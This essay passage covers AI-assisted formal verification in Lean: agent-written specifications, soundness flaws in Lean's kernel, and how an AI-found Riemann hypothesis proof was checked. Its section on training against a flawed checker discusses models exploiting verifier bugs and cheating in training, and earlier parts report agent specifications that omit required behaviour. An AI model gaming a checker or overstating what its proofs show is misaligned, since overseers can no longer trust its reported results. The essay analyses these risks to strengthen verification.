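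A specification can also reveal the answer. For the scikit-learn issue, the specification has to mention infinity, which does not appear in the issue report. Ma and colleagues marked 17 specifications in Nagini, 37 in Velvet and 11 in Lean as unavoidably revealing more about the repair than the issue does. They therefore treat the scores with a supplied specification as an upper bound.

The benefit of formal specifications did not carry over to the larger repairs in SWE-bench Pro. Opus passed the tests on 61.2% of those issues without help, 55.8% to 59.9% with a formal specification, and 73.1% with an English one. The English specifications usually cover more of the surrounding behaviour that has to stay the same, which may explain the difference. A formal specification that describes only the core of a large change could draw the agent's attention away from the rest.

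### How the agent's own specifications failed

Ma and colleagues studied specifications separately from patches by asking Opus for only a specification and an implementation that verifies against it. In each of four runs with Nagini, the implementation verified in at least 499 of 500 attempts. Three auditors with access to the verifier and the real repository functions then looked for faults in the specifications. They accepted 46.0% of the specifications in Nagini, 60.0% in Velvet and 61.4% in Lean.

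The most common fault was unfaithfulness, which the auditors found in 52.2%, 38.0% and 37.2% of the specifications respectively. A specification counted as faithful only if it covered all the behaviour the issue required. In 11% to 16% of cases, a specification made a demand that correct code would not meet.

One example of such an omission comes from a Django issue in which an oversized year crashed a date-entry form. The maintainers' fix returns the text "0-0-0", which the form rejects as an invalid date. Opus's patch instead sent oversized years through the existing code for ordinary invalid dates, which returns the year the user entered. The patch stopped the crash but failed the hidden tests.

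Opus's specification for this patch allowed only two outcomes, a valid date or a fallback, and did not mention the returned text. Nagini accepted the proof on the first attempt. The maintainers' repair would have satisfied the same specification, so proving a patch against that specification could not show whether the patch was correct. In a separate attempt at the same issue, Opus again treated the two kinds of invalid date as one, and all three auditors rejected the specification as unfaithful.

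The joint score catches few of these omissions when the tests pass. A stronger model later re-examined the specifications Opus had written for its joint-score attempts in Nagini and rejected 58.1% of those whose patches had passed the hidden tests. The original auditors had confirmed more than 99% of the attempts they saw. A joint pass therefore means much less when the agent wrote the specification than when it received a correct one.

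The re-examination helped predict which patches would work, even though the model had neither the patches nor the test results. When it rejected the specification, the patch failed the hidden tests 22.3% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it accepted the specification. Difficult issues probably account for part of this difference, since they make both the specification and the patch harder to write.

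### A compression library with two bugs outside its proofs

In *SWE-Proof*, the proof is about a model of the code and not the code that runs. Lean is also a programming language, so a program written in it can be the direct subject of a proof. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect. The main theorem about the new library, lean-zip, states that decompression undoes compression:

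$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d,\ell)) = d$$

This holds for every compression level ℓ and all data d smaller than 2^30 bytes, about one gigabyte. In slides from June 2026, Lean (2026) replaced the fixed limit with one the user can choose.

A proof covers "every possible input", as de Moura writes, but only for the functions and conditions in its theorem. The lean-zip theorem concerns files that the library compressed itself, so it does not cover damaged or malicious files. It would also hold if the compression and decompression functions merely copied their input. Evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib came from running zlib's existing tests.

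*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes an attempt to find bugs in the library. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. The agent used tools that detect memory errors, as well as fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. Sixteen fuzzers made about 105 million runs in 19 hours.

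| Part of the system | What the proofs covered | What the examination found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression in lean-zip | Theorems about their behaviour | No memory errors |
| Archive reader in lean-zip | Nothing | A bug that lets an attacker crash the program |
| Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports running Lean programs | Nothing; users have to trust it | A memory error that affected every version of Lean 4 until then |

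On one reading, verification worked, because neither bug contradicts a theorem. kirancodes considers the absence of memory errors in the Lean code the more remarkable result, and compares it with tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, which found bugs in an unverified part but none in its verified optimisation passes. However, the absence of memory errors is partly due to Lean's design, which prevents many of them even in code that has no theorems. The fuzzing also mainly targeted crashes and memory errors, so it was only a limited test of whether the library's output was right.

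The other reading starts from the user, who runs the whole program. Someone who opens an archive from a stranger depends on the archive reader and the runtime as well as the decompression code, and a crash is just as disruptive if it comes from an unproved part. The claim in the June slides that the AI "proved the code correct" could easily lead a user to expect more than the theorem covers. The post's title has the opposite problem, since it suggests a flaw in the proof, and nobody found one.

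Both readings are right, but the two bugs need different fixes. Lean programmers could write a specification for the archive reader and prove that the reader handles untrusted files safely. More theorems about lean-zip would not have exposed the runtime error, because they describe what its functions compute and don't cover the C++ code underneath. Lean version 4.29.1 fixed that error on 14 April and added checks to related code (Lean, 2026). A similar error there should now crash the program instead of corrupting its memory.

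## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

The memory error that Lean's developers fixed in April was in the runtime, which supports the kernel but does not check proofs. In July 2026, a published false proof exploited a flaw in the kernel to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is nearly a century old, and extensive testing has found no exception.

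### From publication to repair

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, gives the order of events. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", which he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, the statement that stands for a contradiction in Lean, and reported the flaw. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day in version 4.32.2.

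Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the same flaw to "prove" the Collatz conjecture as well. The file is therefore not evidence for or against the conjecture.

A Lean file can define new kinds of mathematical object, and the kernel has to check each definition before a proof may rely on it. The kernel normally catches mistakes in the larger and less trusted code around it, but for one kind of definition it skipped part of the check. Lean's front end, the part of that surrounding code that translates source code into the kernel's language, does perform the skipped part and would have rejected the definition in Kumar's file. The file bypassed the front end with a small program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

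Max, one of two formal-methods specialists who wrote *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, commented that Kumar did not expect people to believe the result. Max describes the file as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses a proof checker that has itself been proved correct. Anyone who reviewed the file could find the trick.

### The layers of checking

In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system. As a precaution, they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, without claiming to know what models intend. They recommend more checks for these proofs than for a colleague's work.

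| Layer | What it guards against | Result for the Collatz flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the file | Unfinished proofs, honest errors in proof-writing tools | Lean accepted the proof |
| Restricting axioms | Hidden placeholders, extra assumptions | No protection, because the flaw needs no extra axiom |
| Comparator | A changed theorem, or code that interferes with the check | The flaw still worked |
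| An independent kernel | Errors that only the official kernel makes | A week-old version of the second kernel accepted the proof |

The second layer lists every axiom a proof depends on. Three axioms are standard in Lean, and a "sorry" anywhere in the proof's dependencies appears as a fourth, even if the theorem itself looks finished.

Comparator checks proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what the proof's code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as data. Once no code from the submission is running, Comparator runs that data through the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the proved theorem matches the trusted statement.

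Keeping hostile code away from the kernel protected comparator from another flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes the fix of 22 July, six days before the Collatz report. An attacker could use this flaw only from a program running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator. The Collatz flaw did, as Lean's developers warn in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because the faulty definition was part of the exported data, which comparator still relied on the kernel to check.

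### Why a second kernel did not settle the matter

Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, but the user has to switch this on, according to its page on Reservoir. Nanoda performs the check that the official kernel skipped, but the version from a week earlier still accepted Kumar's file.

The cause was a separate flaw in nanoda. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's file combined the two flaws, since the part that the official kernel never inspected was also one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such flaws.

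De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two distinct flaws, but that users must keep both kernels up to date. How much a second kernel adds depends on where the proofs come from. If each kernel accepted one in 10,000 of the invalid proofs that people write by mistake, and the two erred independently, both would accept only one in 100 million. But a prover that can exploit a flaw in each kernel with a single file may get an invalid proof accepted every time.

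A third kernel, lean4lean, would not have helped because this part of its code was ported from the official kernel and contained the same flaw. The developers of lean4lean are proving that it implements Lean's logic correctly, but the proof did not yet cover this kind of definition. De Moura expects that finishing the proof would have exposed the flaw.

### A year of AI searches for kernel flaws

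Soundness flaws in Lean used to be rare. According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, throughout its release history. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. If the flaws that became known in July were already there, that search missed them.

Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists fixes for five soundness flaws and one possible flaw, including the two from July. Two of the five flaws affected people who used comparator without an external kernel.

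Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. The first fixes appeared on 21 August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records which checkers each flaw affected. The table compares these three flaws with the Collatz flaw.

| Flaw | Official kernel | Nanoda | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped check on a kind of definition (Collatz) | Affected | Not affected, but an old version had a separate flaw | lean4lean affected |
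| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | Affected | Rejected both exploits | A new checker by Breitner rejected both |
| Incomplete test of whether something is a proposition | Affected | Affected | lean4lean believed unaffected |
| Memory error in the runtime | Affected, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Not affected | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime not affected |

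The third flaw is the most worrying for anyone who relies on several kernels, because a single invalid proof got past two separately written programs. The Collatz file, by contrast, had to combine two unrelated mistakes.

Lean's developers also added checks that address no known flaw but make it harder to turn an undiscovered one into a false proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the kernel now rechecks certain rules that it generates from a definition, where it previously accepted them unchecked. It also does not compute extremely large numbers unless the user raises the limit.

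Some false acceptances don't involve the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as checked because of a flaw in a text-handling function.

### Soundness on paper and in software

The soundness error in the definition of a proof system is a property of an algorithm, and logicians have studied the rules of Lean's algorithm in detail. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite earlier proofs that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with standard set theory plus an assumption about very large infinite sets, meaning that if either system is free of contradictions, so is the other. They also show that the two systems prove the same statements in a large part of mathematics that includes arithmetic. The Collatz conjecture is a statement of arithmetic, so Lean's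 logic can refute it only if the set theory can.

All of this still held in July. De Moura calls the flaw an implementation bug, meaning that the program departed from the logic it was supposed to implement. For statements in the part of mathematics that Bresolin and Mamino cover, the logic's soundness error is 0 as long as the set theory proves only true statements of that kind, which is a stronger condition than being free of contradictions. Before the fix, the program's soundness error was 1, because a prover that exploited the flaw could get any false theorem accepted every time.

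With s = 1, the earlier bound β ≤ α + (1 − α)s reduces to β ≤ 1, so a verifiability rate measured with that version of Lean guarantees nothing about correctness against an arbitrary prover. In practice, the flaw probably affected very few proofs, because only a program that bypassed the front end could reach it. That is a judgement about how people and models had been writing proofs, and no theorem about the kernel supports it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) rejects both the view that Lean code settles a theorem's correctness and the view that soundness bugs make Lean's verdict nearly worthless.

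A pass rate cannot reveal such a flaw. Suppose one model proves 600 of 1,000 theorems, and another proves 550 and gets 50 more accepted by exploiting the kernel. Both score 60%. Rerunning the proofs through a repaired kernel would lower the second model's score to 55%, but this is possible only if someone has saved them. It is therefore worth saving the proofs and recording the version of every checker alongside a published pass rate.

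Lean Kernel Arena publicly compares proof checkers by running them on valid and invalid proofs. In late November 2026, it had 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers each accepted between one and six of the invalid proofs, and the other 27, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none.

A Wilson interval would be misleading because the 97 proofs are not a random sample of the invalid proofs a model might submit, and many target particular mistakes a checker could make. A perfect score shows that a checker handles these cases but gives no upper limit on its soundness error.

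### Training against a flawed checker

Optimisation makes a rare flaw more likely to turn up. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits it. An evaluation with 1,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance of including an exploit, while a training run with ten million attempts will include about ten on average. Amit and colleagues trained their small transformer on the verdicts of a verifier with zero soundness error, so wrong answers could never lead to an update. With a flawed checker, training would make each successful exploit more likely to recur. The effect would be strongest on theorems the model cannot otherwise prove, because only exploits would be rewarded there.

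There is little evidence so far that this has happened. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. Max considers it unclear whether OpenAI's models found all of the flaws through deliberate searches or came across some while cheating in training. Lean's developers attribute the discovery of the three August flaws to adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search.

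Max and his co-author Thomas, who writes programs that extend Lean, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof will escape detection. Max wins if, within a year of their post, such a proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, but nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. Either an exploit or a misstated theorem would count. The Collatz file would not have qualified because its flaw was too easy to spot.

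Max and Thomas both expect more soundness flaws and more cheating by models, so they disagree mainly about detection. Max argues that companies will train models on theorem proving because a machine can grade the results, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas replies that an exploit has to survive many kinds of inspection. For example, Lean's front end reports an error when someone writes the faulty Collatz definition back out as ordinary source code. Comparator's exported file also contains no executable code, so people can examine a suspicious proof safely. His argument is stronger for a short proof of a famous conjecture, which experts will read closely, than for the millions of unread proofs in a training run.

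### Strict and fast checking

Anyone checking this many proofs has to decide how thorough each check should be. AXLE, a proof-checking service from the company Axiom Math, offers an ordinary check and, according to Axiom Math's *comparator*, a slower, more thorough one that runs comparator. The ordinary check also has a faster setting, which compares statements as written instead of first simplifying them with the kernel. Axiom Math's *verify proof* says this setting may very rarely reject valid proofs.

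Those rejections slightly lower a measured pass rate, but they don't let a false theorem through. Leaving out comparator saves time but risks accepting a false theorem. Running the ordinary check on every proof, and comparator only on those that pass, can save much of that time while keeping the protection. If 5% of a million attempts pass, comparator has to run 50,000 times. In training, the reward would have to wait for comparator's result, since otherwise the model would be rewarded for bad proofs that the ordinary check accepted.

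A more thorough procedure can also run on older software. According to one version of its documentation, AXLE's comparator service is limited to Lean 4.21.0, which predates all the kernel fixes described above.

Checking proofs with a second kernel need not take long. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and nanoda takes 16. Running both increases the processor time for kernel checking by about half, excluding the time needed to compile the proofs.

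### More kernels, and kernels with proofs

After the Collatz incident, Lean's developers promised more testing and more independent kernels. They have also simplified parts of Lean's logic to make kernels easier to write. They responded to the report quickly, but the file had been public for three days by then, and a repair protects only those who install it. It also doesn't help with proofs that an older kernel has already accepted unless someone checks them again.

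Two days after the fix, Lawrence Paulson, who has long worked on proof assistants, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. He favours a design in which the programming language lets other code create a theorem only by calling a small set of trusted rules. Such a system does not need to store complete proofs for later checking. Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that then breaks down too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed.

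Three weeks later, nanoda rejected both exploits of one of the August flaws, which was evidence against the comparison. The exploits were already known to be invalid, so the test shows that a second kernel can catch such an error, but not that one had done so in ordinary use. Paulson's point about complexity still holds, and he acknowledges that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have also had soundness bugs. Also, if a system stores no proofs, an independent kernel has nothing to check.

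Adding kernels helps less when they share mistakes. A kernel with its own correctness proof addresses this problem more directly. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a single command can recheck a project with the official kernel and four others. One of them, con-leche, is written in Lean and comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. A skipped check like the one in July would have made this proof fail.

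The proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler or runtime. It also relies on the official Lean kernel that checked it, although other kernels can recheck it. To guard against errors in Lean's runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean's runtime and Rust's share the same bug.

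The tradeoff is some loss of completeness. In the Arena, con-leche accepted none of the invalid proofs, but it declined to process 6 of the 150 valid ones. Breitner had just finished con-leche when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, and con-leche was one of the checkers people used on it.

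## How the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude and published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) reports that the code has no comments and that Alpöge held back a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

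Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeros of the zeta function ζ(s), which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the real part of s is greater than 1 and extends to every complex number except 1. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis states that every other zero has real part 1/2. This implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

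A verifiability rate doesn't help judge such a proof, because there is one theorem and one submission. The only rate that comes to mind is the success rate of claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. These appear every year, as Maier notes, and almost all of them are wrong.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had set out on Xena four questions to ask about a Lean repository, particularly one that an AI has written:

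1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in the kernel?

He wrote the post after OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from section 5. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these papers, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

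### A statement that was already there

The first question is often the hardest, and here it was the easiest. Lean's Mathlib library already contained the hypothesis as a one-line definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

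Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the condition s ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. David Loeffler, who built Mathlib's zeta function with Michael Stoll, first announced the formal hypothesis without this condition. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Since the value isn't 0, the condition makes no difference, and Lean can prove that too.

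The line also depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ. Mathlib contains proofs that its ζ equals the familiar sum when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties away from 1, so a reader can check that this is the right ζ without following how Mathlib constructs it.

It is even possible to avoid ζ altogether. By combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation, volunteers obtained Robin's inequality,

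$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \log\log n \quad\text{for every } n>5040$$

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's complex analysis can check this much more elementary statement instead. Maier reports that the combined result passed a full run of comparator.

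Checking the formal statements of other famous problems takes far more reading. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relied on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib when Buzzard wrote. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of those that define the exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

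### Compiling the library

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Alpöge's library is larger still. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled all of it without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He used Lean 4.33.1, which already included the fix for the Collatz flaw. By the next day, dozens of people had reported successful builds that produced the same exported proof, including one build in a sandbox with no network connection. The matching exports make it very unlikely that the file the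 kernels checked depended on anything specific to one person's machine.

### Matching the theorem to the statement

A theorem called "riemannHypothesis" might state something other than the Riemann hypothesis, for instance if the author had altered a definition in the copy of Mathlib that came with the proof. Sutherland compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official ones and found them byte-for-byte identical.

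The community also wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two independent tools compared this trusted statement with what the library proves. The comparison mode of con-leche, Breitner's verified kernel, reported a match at 21:19 UTC on the first day, and the comparison stage of the second tool, comparator, also passed that day. Sutherland's audit showed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof uses no hidden placeholder or extra assumption.

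### Ruling out a kernel flaw

According to Maier, parts of the library use proof-writing tools that skip the usual checks in Lean's front end and leave the kernel as the only safeguard. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture had also bypassed the front end, so checking the proof with several kernels was worthwhile. The table shows Sutherland's results at 22:05 UTC on 20 November.

| Checker | What it examined | Result | Time |
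|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Each compiled file | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda | Exported proof | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Exported proof | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Each compiled file | Accepted all 175,187, five of them only with a higher step limit | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Exported proof | Declined to process it | – |
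| Official kernel | Exported proof | Still running | – |

The two older versions declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. This was a failure of completeness and is not evidence for or against the proof's validity. An automatic scoring system that relied on either version and counted only acceptances would still have marked the proof as a failure.

The sources disagree about the last row. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed the official kernel among the checkers that had examined the exported proof. Maier writes that on the morning of 22 November the kernel's runs on the full export had not produced a result, and neither had the kernel stages of comparator, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. The certification may therefore have come slightly before the slowest check finished. That check would have added little assurance, since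 the same kernel had already accepted every compiled file and other kernels had accepted the export.

The delay mattered even less once a shorter proof appeared. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a complete check at the University of Waterloo the next day. In a five-hour run, comparator confirmed the statements and ran six kernels, including nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and all six accepted the proof. Waterloo's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

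Strictly speaking, this was a check of a different proof, built on a different version of Mathlib. The theorem statements are the same text in both releases, but Sutherland found some differences in lower-level definitions and had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. This hardly affects the reliability of the result, because each proof passed against the Mathlib version it was built on.

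### The generalised hypothesis

Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. His library proves it for Dirichlet L-functions. These resemble the zeta function, but each term of the sum is multiplied by a number from a repeating pattern, and they help describe the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for claims about much broader families of functions, which the library does not cover.

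The communities' certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, but the machine checks by Sutherland and Rubinstein covered all five of the library's main theorems, three of which concern Dirichlet L-functions. So Buzzard's last three questions have the same answers for the generalised hypothesis as for the classical one. The answer to the first question differs because the three Dirichlet statements come from the release itself, not from Mathlib.

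They are short, but their details matter. One says that every zero with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. Consider the pattern with coefficient 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. Its L-function is

$$L(s) = (1-2^{-s})\,\zeta(s)$$

and the first factor is zero whenever s = 2πik/log 2 for a whole number k. All of these points have real part 0. If the statement had said "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", it would have been false.

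Rubinstein explains why the five formal statements correctly express the intended claims, and Artificial Wasteland removes their conditions one at a time and proves in Lean what goes wrong. Neither found a fault in the statements. The Dirichlet version is therefore also proved, although its statement has been scrutinized less than the one in Mathlib.

### Accepting a proof before understanding it

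None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge writes that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and two days after the release Maier judged that nobody could explain it from beginning to end.

Mathematicians began to work out the argument at once. An illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three stages. The first establishes an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict this bound. The third uses a symmetry of the function to rule out nontrivial zeros with real part less than 1/2. The last two stages use familiar methods. The first is the difficult one, and it draws on a large part of modern number theory.

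Written accounts of the proof have so far stopped at the same step. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft, reduces the upper limit to 13 hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2 December 2026) gives a short derivation of the theorem but does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

The Lean certificate will not cover written accounts of the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a result about fluid flow that OpenAI had announced with both a written proof and a Lean proof. They showed that the two proofs did not correspond, so Lean's acceptance of one did not establish that the other was correct. A future textbook proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain a mistake even though the theorem is certain, so people will need to check that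 proof separately.

Some mathematicians objected to how Alpöge released the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), quotes Conrad and disagrees, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He thinks the objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, which is no longer the case. He ends his post with "Now the work on RH can begin," and he still tells students that understanding is the goal.

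How much the lack of understanding matters depends on what one wants from a proof. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. Six weeks before the release, he wrote in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and unusually reliable. The Lean proof supplies most of that. Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, considers a Lean certificate the strongest check available but expects distilling the ideas to take years.

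A reader of Calegari's post compared the Lean proof to the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians accepted although no single person understands all of it. The comparison only partly helps Alpöge, because people wrote the classification and each part had at least one author who understood it. Much of the Lean proof may not yet be understood by anyone.

A second manuscript shows how a proof is judged without a formal version. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who claims to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. Conrad had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had reported problems that AI models had found in it. Calegari doubts the draft for other reasons but gives these reports little weight, because models often treat easily fixed errors as serious. Expert readers will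 have to settle the matter, and their opinion of Masullo's earlier claims will influence how many of them read the draft.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the institute still listed the problem as active on 24 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

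### Why the prover's record did not matter

Checking the proof did not require knowing how often Claude's proofs are right, how many attempts at this theorem had failed, or whether Anthropic is trustworthy. The first two would have mattered a great deal with a weaker checker. Suppose one in 1,000 claimed proofs of the hypothesis is valid. Approval by GPT-5.5 roughly triples the odds that a proof is valid, so it would have raised the probability from 0.1% to about 0.3%. If a checker instead accepted one in a billion false proofs, its approval would leave about a one-in-a-million chance of error. If the soundness error is zero, neither the starting probability nor the number of attempts matters, because a false proof fails every time.

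No one has measured such an error rate for Lean's kernels, and the Collatz file had shown that they can accept an invalid proof. The case for trusting the verdict is that kernels written by different people in different programming languages accepted the same proof, and two of those kernels have correctness proofs. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

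Trust in the developer is hard to exclude, because Claude was also involved in the checking. It had written con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A sceptic can still check the proof without con-leche or Claude Code, because Nanoda and the official kernel are separate from con-leche, and Sutherland published the exported proof with checksums and instructions. Repeating the fastest check takes about 50 gigabytes of memory and, on a machine like Sutherland's, under four minutes.

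Checking the proof depended on conditions that ordinary tasks rarely meet. People with no stake in this proof had written down the exact claim before anyone had proved it. Proving that claim was also all the task required, whereas a software specification often leaves out a requirement. Alpöge and Claude could express every step in a form that a machine can check, which nobody can do for a medical diagnosis or a sales forecast. Because the theorem was famous, dozens of people devoted time and computing power to checking the proof within a day.

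Even in Lean, an ordinary result gets less attention. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the site applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind its own articles. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements in the articles went beyond what the files prove.
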